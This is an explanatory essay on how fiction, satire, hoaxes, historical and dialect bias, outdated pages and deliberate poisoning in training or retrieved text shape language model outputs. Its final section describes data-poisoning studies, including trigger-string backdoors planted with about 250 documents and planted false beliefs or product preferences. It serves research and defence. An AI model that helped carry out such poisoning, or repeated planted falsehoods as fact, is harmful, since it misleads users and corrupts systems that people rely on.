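Pretraining corpora contain a lot of fiction, and models are good at recognising the best-known examples. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether 24 famous fictional things and their real counterparts were real or fictional. The pairs included Hogwarts and Eton College, and the planets Tatooine and Mercury. On average, the model gave the real things a 99.4% probability of being real and the fictional ones 0.2%.

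Models can probably recognize famous fiction as fiction because people write so much about it. Nothing in a Harry Potter novel states that Hogwarts is invented, but thousands of reviews, encyclopedia articles and interviews with the author make it clear. A one-off joke on a parenting forum has no such commentary to identify it as a joke.

Fine-tuning can damage this ability. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic documents about AI models with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. The model's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, although the training was about something else. The researchers then trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting changes in its weights to the chat model. This did less damage, raising the probability for Harry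 Potter to 25%. The table shows how far apart the models kept real and unreal things, measured as the difference between their average probabilities of being real, in percentage points:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Real things vs known fiction | Real things vs made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chat model | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Chat model trained on the documents | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| Changes learned on the base model, then added | 63.0 | 69.7 |

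The method that did less damage still taught false claims effectively. In a test with five false claims, it scored 82 out of 100 for getting the model to adopt them, compared with 93 for training the chat model directly. Late fine-tuning therefore explains much of the confusion about Harry Potter, but a model can absorb false documents at an earlier stage too. Labels also helped when Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of every document. The average probability that the directly trained model gave to known fiction being real fell from 52% to 26%. Slocum and colleagues had used a similar tag in their main experiments.

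Models seem to cope better with fiction they recognise. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open models a list of 100 statements, then asked whether a separate, true statement was correct. Some lists contained claims from known fiction, such as that the cartoon character SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in Jamoates. The unfamiliar names generally changed the models' answers more, and models given them often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

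### What models learn from realistic fiction

Most invented text on the web is little known and realistic. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent about 100 plausible events with made-up people and places and describe each event in several styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts and social media feeds. They then trained several base models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

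After training only on the documents, the models became better at multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. Varied documents helped more than structured fact sheets about the same events, which helped least even though the models had almost memorised them. A joke that people retell as a news parody, a forum story and a blog post may therefore affect a model more than one that they copy word for word. Deduplication makes this worse because it removes the copies and keeps the retellings.

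Scores also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from learning what the events GPT-4o invents tend to look like. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model takes an event to be real, since a model can answer questions about Hogwarts while classifying it as fictional. The study shows that models learn information from realistic fiction, but it doesn't test whether they would later present that information as fact.

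### Satire in search results

With retrieval, a joke can determine an answer even if it appears on only one page, as long as the search program finds it. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are written answers above its ordinary search results, to all users in the United States. People soon shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google's account, *AI Overviews*, traced the answers to pages that its search had found, not to the model's training data.

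Before the answer about rocks spread online, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few people had written seriously about it. Google calls this a data void, a subject on which the web has little good material. One of the few pages that addressed the question was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Readers there did not see the name of a humour site, which would have warned them, and the publisher had an apparent connection to rocks.

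The glue answer came from a forum, where it had been a joke or an attempt to provoke people. Google notes that forums are often a good source of first-hand information, so excluding them would also remove useful text. On infant sleep, it would remove the joke about the curtain rail and the false reply about choking, but also any correct replies from experienced parents.

AI Overviews are designed to show only information that top search results support. This can stop a model from inventing an answer, but not from repeating a joke, because the satirical page did support the advice about rocks. Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It built better detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and humour, and restricted user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice.

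It is hard to tell from this episode how common such errors were. Many of the screenshots people shared were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers in general. Google also said AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, but gave no number.

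Two years later, another search engine, DuckDuckGo, made a similar mistake. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reports that in June 2026 its AI-generated results falsely stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to the answer, he had caught it from Vice President J.D. Vance, who had also died. Vance's death from rabies was a running joke on a Reddit forum whose members try to feed false information to AI models, so this was partly deliberate poisoning. Dellinger also blames the software for combining sources badly and inventing connections between them.

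Many good web pages cover an American president, but very few address whether he has rabies. Newspapers don't normally report that a politician is free of a disease, so a search for the rumour may return mostly the rumour. A human reader would notice that no newspaper had reported the president's death. A system that only looks for pages supporting an answer will miss this lack of coverage, which is the evidence against the claim. DuckDuckGo's service used several small models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano, and more capable models might have flagged the story as doubtful.

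### The invented disease bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to trace how false information moves through the systems that supply language models. The condition supposedly came from using computer screens and caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the case in *Nature* in April 2026.

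The team first published two blog posts on Medium, then two fake studies on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues that the studies were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up. The name of the disease was also a clue, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

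Chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The first chatbot answers in *Nature*'s account date from 13 April 2024, after the blog posts but before either preprint. They can't have come from the fake studies, so they aren't evidence of how a model handles a paper explicitly labelled as made up.

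The dates also make training an unlikely source. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model. For the blog posts to have affected a model's weights by 13 April, a developer would have had to collect them, train on them and release the model within a few months at most. Even then, the two posts would have been a tiny part of the corpus.

Retrieval fits the dates much better. The team had invented the word, so a search for it could find little except their own posts. This made the word an almost perfect data void. A chatbot that could search the web could have found the posts soon after they went online.

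A leading question could also have produced some of the answers. Asking what causes bixonimania implies that it exists, and a model can give a plausible description even if it has never encountered the word. *Shared Imagination* (2024) reports a test of this weakness in models of the same period. When researchers showed the models a paragraph about an invented concept and asked whether it was real, the models often classified it correctly as invented. When the researchers instead asked a question about the concept and included "the concept does not exist" among the possible answers, the models chose that option much less often.

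A leading question can't explain everything, though. Nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, so Gemini must have guessed that detail or got it from the user's question or a page it retrieved. When a user described only symptoms and a chatbot replied with the name of the disease, in April 2024, it almost certainly got the name through retrieval. Repeating each question with search turned off, and then again with a new made-up name that appeared nowhere online, would have helped separate the explanations. If a chatbot had described the new disease just as confidently, the question alone would have been enough to produce the answer.

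The sources of later answers are harder to identify. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania to a user with these symptoms in 2025. Developers could have trained new models on the blog posts and preprints by then, so an answer could have come from the weights, retrieval or both. Osmanovic Thunström has said she was surprised by how seriously the systems took preprints, which may be true of these later answers but can't be true of the first ones.

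Some scientists also cited the fake studies, apparently without reading them, and one of the citing papers has since been retracted. These citations repeat the claim but leave out the signs that it was invented, such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise and the author's name. The preprint server has removed both studies, but copies and citations may remain in existing corpora. A Wikipedia page and press coverage now identify bixonimania as a hoax, so models trained on newer text are more likely to recognise it as one.

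## How historical bias in text becomes model bias

A model can learn a bias from sentences that are all true, so removing every false claim, joke and hoax from a corpus would still leave it biased. Historical bias has two sources. One is an accurate record of an unequal past, such as old newspaper reports in which nearly every chief executive is a man. The other is a belief that experts have since abandoned, such as the belief that babies should sleep on their stomachs. Representation bias, or skewed coverage, is a separate problem.

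Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that historical bias can exist even in perfectly measured and sampled data. They give the example of an image search for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results in which 5% of the CEOs were women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show a higher proportion. Suresh and Guttag argue that the people affected should help judge whether an accurate reflection of the world does harm, and that their judgment may conflict with the data.

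Fact-checking can leave a gender imbalance in a corpus unchanged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 true statements about chief executives and 200 false ones, and 95% of each set are about men. Removing every false statement leaves that percentage the same.

Collecting more text doesn't always help either. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector makes more mistakes on women's faces. She adds more pictures of women, and it improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on software that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and nothing changes, because the new ratings undervalue women just as the old ones did. The remedies differ for text too:

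| Problem | Example | Does removing false text help? | Does adding text help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record of an unequal past | Reports of company appointments in 1960 | No | Only if the new text has different proportions |
| Outdated belief | A 1980 childcare manual | Yes, if the fact-checker knows the current evidence | Yes, if it gives the current advice |
| Skewed coverage | Few pages about a medicine sold only in Nigeria | No | Yes, if it covers what is missing |

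### Learning from words that occur together

During pretraining, a model learns to predict words from how often they co-occur, or appear near each other, in the training text. If 95% of the pronouns that follow "the chief executive said that" are "he", the model gives "he" a probability of about 95% among pronouns in that position, even if no text claims that men make better executives.

Researchers can measure skewed co-occurrence by comparing a group's share of the mentions of a disease with its share of the patients:

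over-representation = share of mentions ÷ share of patients

If Black people account for 60% of the mentions and 30% of the patients, their over-representation is 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2. A value of 1 would mean that their share of the mentions equals their share of the patients.

Accurate writing can overrepresent a group by a factor of 2. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are Black, and that writers state the race of 35% of the Black patients but only 10% of the others. The text then mentions race for 105 Black patients and 70 others, so Black patients make up 60% of the mentions but 30% of the patients. Every sentence is true and no patient is missing from the records, so the skew comes entirely from writers' choices about when to mention race.

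### Disease and race in the training text

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted such mentions in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. For 18 diseases, they searched for words about race and gender up to 50 words before or after the disease's name. Only 8% of the disease mentions had a race term nearby, compared with 43% for gender. Where a race term did appear, the shares were far from those in the US population:

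| Group | Share of race mentions | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.70% | 12.05% | 3.8 |
| White | 37.66% | 57.84% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 7.89% | 18.73% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.58% | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 2.31% | 0.68% | 3.4 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.86% | 0.19% | 4.5 |

These ratios divide by population, not by patients, so a disease that is more common among Black people would raise the first one even if the text were not skewed. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared the mentions with estimates of who has each disease. Black people were still over-represented for every disease except hepatitis B. Some of the excess may be an artefact, since a keyword search for "black" also counts its use as a colour. Another likely cause is what the researchers call the "white default", the habit of stating people's race only if they are not white.

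They then compared the text with patient cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 over-represented Black patients even more than the text did, most clearly for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease). A low temperature setting might explain part of this, because at a temperature of 0.5, a group with a 60% probability appears in 69% of the cases.

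In other results, the model's bias didn't match the bias in the text. Hispanic people were under-represented in the text about tuberculosis but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the corpus, or connect race to illness through a third subject such as poverty. OpenAI has also not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

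### How closely models follow the counts

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by testing models with a known training corpus. They used Pythia and Mamba, two families of open models trained only on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned in the Pile near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease.

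To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. If the rankings agree on seven and disagree on three, τ is 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

The models usually followed the Pile more closely than they followed real prevalence, especially for gender, but they didn't follow either strongly. White people were the most mentioned racial group in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often put Black people first. Chen and colleagues describe the agreement on the top racial group as "generally poor". For gender, larger models followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones. Larger models might be expected to match the frequencies better, but a sentence's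 probability depends on much more than how often two words appear near each other. The match was no closer for diseases that the Pile mentions more often.

Agreement with real prevalence was near zero. Official figures were available for only 15 of the diseases, and they were rates, such as cases per 10,000 people in each group. The test sentences were about which group most patients belong to, which also depends on the size of each group. If a disease were twice as common among Native Americans as among white people, there would still be more than 40 white patients for every Native American one, given the population shares above. A model that called the patients "usually white" would be right but would disagree with the rates. This problem doesn't affect the gender comparison, because there are about as many men as women, and agreement there was no better.

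The two counts also differ on which racial group is mentioned most often, with Black people first in RedPajama and white people first in the Pile. Both corpora contain a lot of Common Crawl text, so the difference may come partly from the choice of diseases and keywords. Neither count could reliably separate "white" as a race from other uses of the word, as in "white blood cells".

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens with models trained on the general corpora SlimPajama and FineWeb. On questions about prescribing opioids, the models treated demographic groups differently. These differences varied with both the corpus and the model's design, and were often unpredictable. Changing the corpus therefore changes a model's bias, but word counts may not predict which group will be affected or in which direction.

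### Prejudice against a dialect

Race can influence a model even if the text never mentions it. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 mostly English corpora. They found it in as few as 0.007% of documents in these corpora, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline. Most quality filters they tested were also more likely to remove it than mainstream English.

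The real amounts are probably even lower. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, more than half of the texts that the classifier had flagged had no identifiable features of the dialect. Many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the genuine examples were song lyrics, and some texts that resembled the dialect came from companies' social media accounts. According to the study, more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, but the three speakers hardly agreed on which ones.

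In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what models associate with African American English. Their method, matched guise probing, presents the same message in two dialects. One tweet reads "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives that might follow. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the natural log of the ratio is 0.69. If the average of these logs across many pairs is positive, the model associates the word with African American English.

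The researchers ran the test on 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models most strongly associated with African American English were closer to the stereotypes of African Americans that Americans reported in 1933 than to those reported in later surveys. For three of the model families, the top five adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The associations were much more positive when the researchers explicitly mentioned African Americans. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not adequately explain the result.

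Overt and covert bias responded differently to human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings steer a model towards answers they prefer. The table compares GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 for very negative adjectives to 2 for very positive ones:

| Associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, with race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
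| Covert, with dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in covert prejudice was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models similarly showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. The bias also affected decisions. In an invented murder trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

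Hofmann and colleagues argue that filtering and human feedback remove much of the open racism because developers recognise it, but that nothing in the usual process teaches a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it by training models on altered corpora.

Newer models have the same problem. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35 pairs of texts that differed only in dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer:

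| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first gap may partly reflect informality, because the dialect versions used spellings such as "gon'" and the experiment had no equally casual version in standard English. That explanation is less convincing for intelligence.

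In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by three percentage points on average. Studies of human employers find the opposite. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected a form of bias that auditors often test for. Most effects of names on other judgements were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. An employer that audited such a model only by changing names could conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or even favoured them.

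Most of these tests give the model one text at a time, whereas an employer compares applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then together. They measured the gap between dialects as Cohen's *d*, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap was 52% larger on average when the model rated the tweets together. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but the increase was not consistent in further versions of Llama.

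Naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that overt bias is milder, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet as African American English. A model could easily have learned to describe the group politely without learning to ignore the label when it rates someone's writing.

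### When old text outnumbers the correction

Outdated claims can outnumber current ones because they had years to accumulate. If a medical guideline stood for 15 years and writers published 1,000 pages a year repeating it, there would be 15,000 old pages when it changed. Two years later, at the same pace, there would be 2,000 new pages, so only about 12% of the total would be right. If all the old pages stayed online, the new pages would take 15 years to match them in number.

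Repeated crawling can increase the share of outdated pages, because corpora such as FineWeb keep copies of the same page from different crawls. If each old page appears ten times and each new page twice, the share of correct pages falls from 12% to under 3%. The advice on infant sleep changed in the early 1990s, before most of today's web existed, so correct pages have probably had time to outnumber the outdated ones. When a guideline changed only last year, correct pages have had much less time to accumulate.

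In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how far this shifts models toward older text. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which can differ from the cutoff date its developer reports.

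The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they fitted the 2019 versions of its articles best. One cause was that new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old text. Another was that deduplication missed near-copies of the same article, so several old versions stayed in the corpus. The FalconRW model fitted versions from around January 2020 best. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model learned from copies on other sites.

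The effective cutoff of models trained on the Pile did match their stated date of March 2020. The Pile's developers had included that month's Wikipedia three times, which suggests repeating a current source can outweigh older copies. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, so a 2019 effective cutoff doesn't prove the model will give a 2019 answer to every question.

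Language models sometimes give outdated answers. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, named Yoshihide Suga as Japan's current prime minister. He had left office in 2021, so the correct answer had been available for about a year before the data ended.

A model can give an outdated answer because a fact changed after its training data ended, or even though the fact changed before then. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from Llama 2. For Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who still held the office when its data ended, so the corpus could not have included reports of his successor taking over. For the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel,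 who had left before the data ended. Better weighting of the corpus might have prevented the error about Tuchel, but not the one about Wolf.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They scored each method of detecting changed facts by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen changed fact as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Methods that looked for uncertain, inconsistent or incorrect answers scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

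The classifier can't detect events that the model has never encountered, so it may instead pick up signs that a particular fact was likely to change. If reviewers had time to check only a fifth of the answers, using the classifier to choose which ones would have found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a method based on how quickly that kind of fact tends to change.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because their answer keys also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable portion of the questions in five widely used factuality tests are out of date. On those questions, a model can lose a point for giving the current answer and gain one for giving the old one.

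Discarded beliefs are harder to handle than changed facts. A 2021 page that names Suga as Japan's prime minister was correct when it was written, so a model only needs the date to interpret it. But a 1980 page that recommends stomach sleeping for babies was already wrong, and the model needs other text to learn that doctors have changed their minds. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that a "non-negligible portion" of documents in major corpora support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat. Chatbots have also repeated discredited ideas about race and the body.

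### Describing the world and making decisions

One argument against correcting historical bias is that a model should describe the world as it is. A journalist who asks how many Fortune 500 companies had a female chief executive in 2018 needs the answer 5%, not the share that would be fair. A model that ignored how much more common lupus is in women could miss diagnoses. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues oppose simply deleting all demographic references. They also warn that matching the text to population shares could make small groups almost disappear from a model's output.

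But this argument defends only accurate associations, and many that models learn are inaccurate. The patients GPT-4 described were Black more often than real patients are. A verb form in an ordinary tweet is not evidence that its writer is "lazy". Even a figure that was accurate in 2018 becomes false if a model presents it as current. Someone who wants models to describe reality accurately therefore has good reason to correct these errors.

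Decisions need a standard beyond accuracy, because a true statement about a group can be the wrong basis for judging a person. If 95% of past chief executives were men, and there were equal numbers of men and women, then a man was 19 times as likely as a woman to have held the job. That ratio includes the effects of past exclusion and doesn't measure how well a particular woman would do the job. A model that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past executives would repeat the exclusion even if all its information about history were accurate.

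People can disagree about how much of a recorded difference between groups is unfair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts two assumptions. Under "we're all equal", groups have the same underlying abilities, so a gap in the records indicates bias. Under "what you see is what you get", the records measure those abilities fairly, and the gap is a legitimate basis for different outcomes. More text of the same kind can't show which assumption is right, since both predict the same gap in the corpus.

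The right standard also depends on the field. Suresh and Guttag note that predictions which ignore group membership might make sense in hiring, where using gender or ethnicity is illegal, but would be inappropriate in medicine, where those traits help explain a patient's symptoms. The same foundation model may serve both an employer and a hospital. Removing an association from its weights to protect job applicants could harm patients, so part of the correction has to happen separately for each use.

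## How much bad text it takes to change a model

A false forum reply of 100 tokens is a minute part of a corpus of 15 trillion, so one might expect the good text to drown it out. For a model's general quality, this is roughly what happens. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers corrupted a known share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results approximately followed a power law:

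Δ(ε) ≈ *C* ε^*a*

The constants *C* and *a* varied with model size and training length. Reducing the share of corrupted text to a hundredth of its original level would reduce the damage to general quality to a hundredth if *a* were 1, and to a tenth if *a* were 0.5. In both cases, the damage shrinks towards zero as the share does.

A false claim competes only with other text on the same subject. If a corpus contains a mistake about infant sleep, adding pages on other subjects does not correct it. To find out how much false text it takes to change a model, researchers mostly use data poisoning. They deliberately place false or harmful text in the training data, so they know exactly how much of it the model received.

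### False medical articles at one token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by counting mentions of 60 medical topics in the Pile, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these topics appear more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents.

The researchers then sorted the Pile's sources by how easily unchecked text could enter them. Common Crawl and Stack Exchange counted as vulnerable, while PubMed and Wikipedia counted as stable. According to Amplyfi, a market intelligence company, 27.4% of the medical concepts were in vulnerable sources. That figure measures exposure to tampering, not accuracy. Books published before 1919 count as stable because nobody can alter them, even though their medicine may be out of date.

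The team trained seven 1.3-billion-parameter models, one clean and six poisoned, on 31.4 billion tokens. For each poisoned model, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The poisoned models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, more harmful text about other medical subjects.

To look for a lower limit, the researchers trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens and reduced the share of false text, this time about vaccines. The smallest share that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, or one token in 100,000:

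104.7 billion × 0.00001 ≈ 1.05 million tokens

According to a study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, 0.001% of the training data amounted to 2,000 articles, and replacing that much with misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The increase is probably 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, so a relative rise of 4.8% would mean an increase from about 6.7% to 7%. The reviewers read hundreds of passages, but they would have needed to read tens of thousands to detect a change that small.

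False text makes up a larger share of the text on its topic than of the whole corpus. On average, each of the 60 topics appears in 0.075% of the Pile's documents. If text on vaccines made up the same share of the Pile's tokens, false articles amounting to 0.001% of the corpus would be about 1.3% of the text on vaccines. The true figure is probably higher, because many documents that mention a topic are mainly about something else.

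The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. This is not very surprising, because the benchmarks consist of exam-style questions from across medicine, few of which can have been about the targeted topics. One benchmark, the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, has only 272 questions. Models this small also tend to do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores could not have fallen much.

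### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because the benchmarks missed the problem, Alber and colleagues built a tool to check the text a model produces. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". GPT-4 converts the medical claims in a passage into triplets. The tool then searches 416,302 triplets compiled from PubMed for the closest match, and flags a claim if it finds no matching relationship. A separate step handles negation, since the tool would otherwise reject the true statement that aspirin does not treat a hemorrhagic stroke.

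The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 ÷ (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The 85.7% score depends heavily on the share of test passages that were harmful. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also gives the check's overall accuracy, 78.1%. All three figures can be true only if about 71% of the passages were harmful and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If 70 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, as in the model with the lowest dose, the check would catch 64 of them but also flag more than 500 harmless answers, so only about 11% of its warnings would be correct.

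The check also flags a new treatment as a false claim if the graph doesn't include it, and it may pass an outdated one because PubMed still contains the old papers. A second graph, a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, worked less well. It had so few relationships that the software could not connect appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

### When the number of documents matters more than the share

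Alber and colleagues expressed the amount of false text as a share of the corpus. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 false articles for a similar effect, 20 times as many as in the experiment. The estimate assumes that the amount needed grows with the corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of bad documents needed to teach a model a different kind of behaviour did not grow with model size. They trained 72 models of four sizes, giving larger models more text, as developers do. Some training documents contained a trigger, a particular string of characters, followed by gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt and then produce gibberish.

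With 100 such documents the models did not learn this behaviour, but with 250 they did at every size. The 250 documents had about 420,000 tokens in total, a share that fell steeply as the corpus grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

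In further tests, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The reason is probably that clean text does not compete with a trigger. The string appears nowhere else in the corpus, so gibberish follows it every time, however many clean pages are added. Correct pages about infant sleep, however, compete with wrong ones, and a larger corpus normally contains more of both. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be used to estimate how many mistaken forum replies would change a model's advice.

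The finding about triggers may be a better guide for subjects that hardly anyone writes about. A made-up word such as bixonimania resembles a trigger because no other text contradicts the few pages that use it. The same could be true of a rare drug interaction described on a handful of pages. But learning a fixed response to a fixed string is simpler than learning a claim and applying it to differently worded questions, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

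Full-pretraining experiments on planting false beliefs without a trigger have used larger doses. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, were conversations that favoured one product over another or got a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. The finished chat models leaned towards the planted answers, even when the question was worded differently. Smaller shares, down to 0.0001%, were tested only for a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. That attack had a clear effect from 0.001% upwards.

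All these doses are amounts in the final training data, after any filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work largely ignored how crawling and curation affect harmful text, and they propose a way to estimate how much of it reaches the training data.

### The share of false statements on one subject

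If a false claim competes with true ones on the same subject, its effect should depend on the proportion of each. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested this by training existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements about 52 subjects. For example, a true statement gave the capital of France as Paris, and its false counterpart gave it as Marseille. The statements imitated social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing.

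When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Roughly another 30% of the answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, the false answer's share was about 10% when 10% of the statements were false and 43% when half were, close to its share of the training statements. Even when all the statements were false, this share stayed below 100%, presumably because the models had learned the correct facts in their original training.

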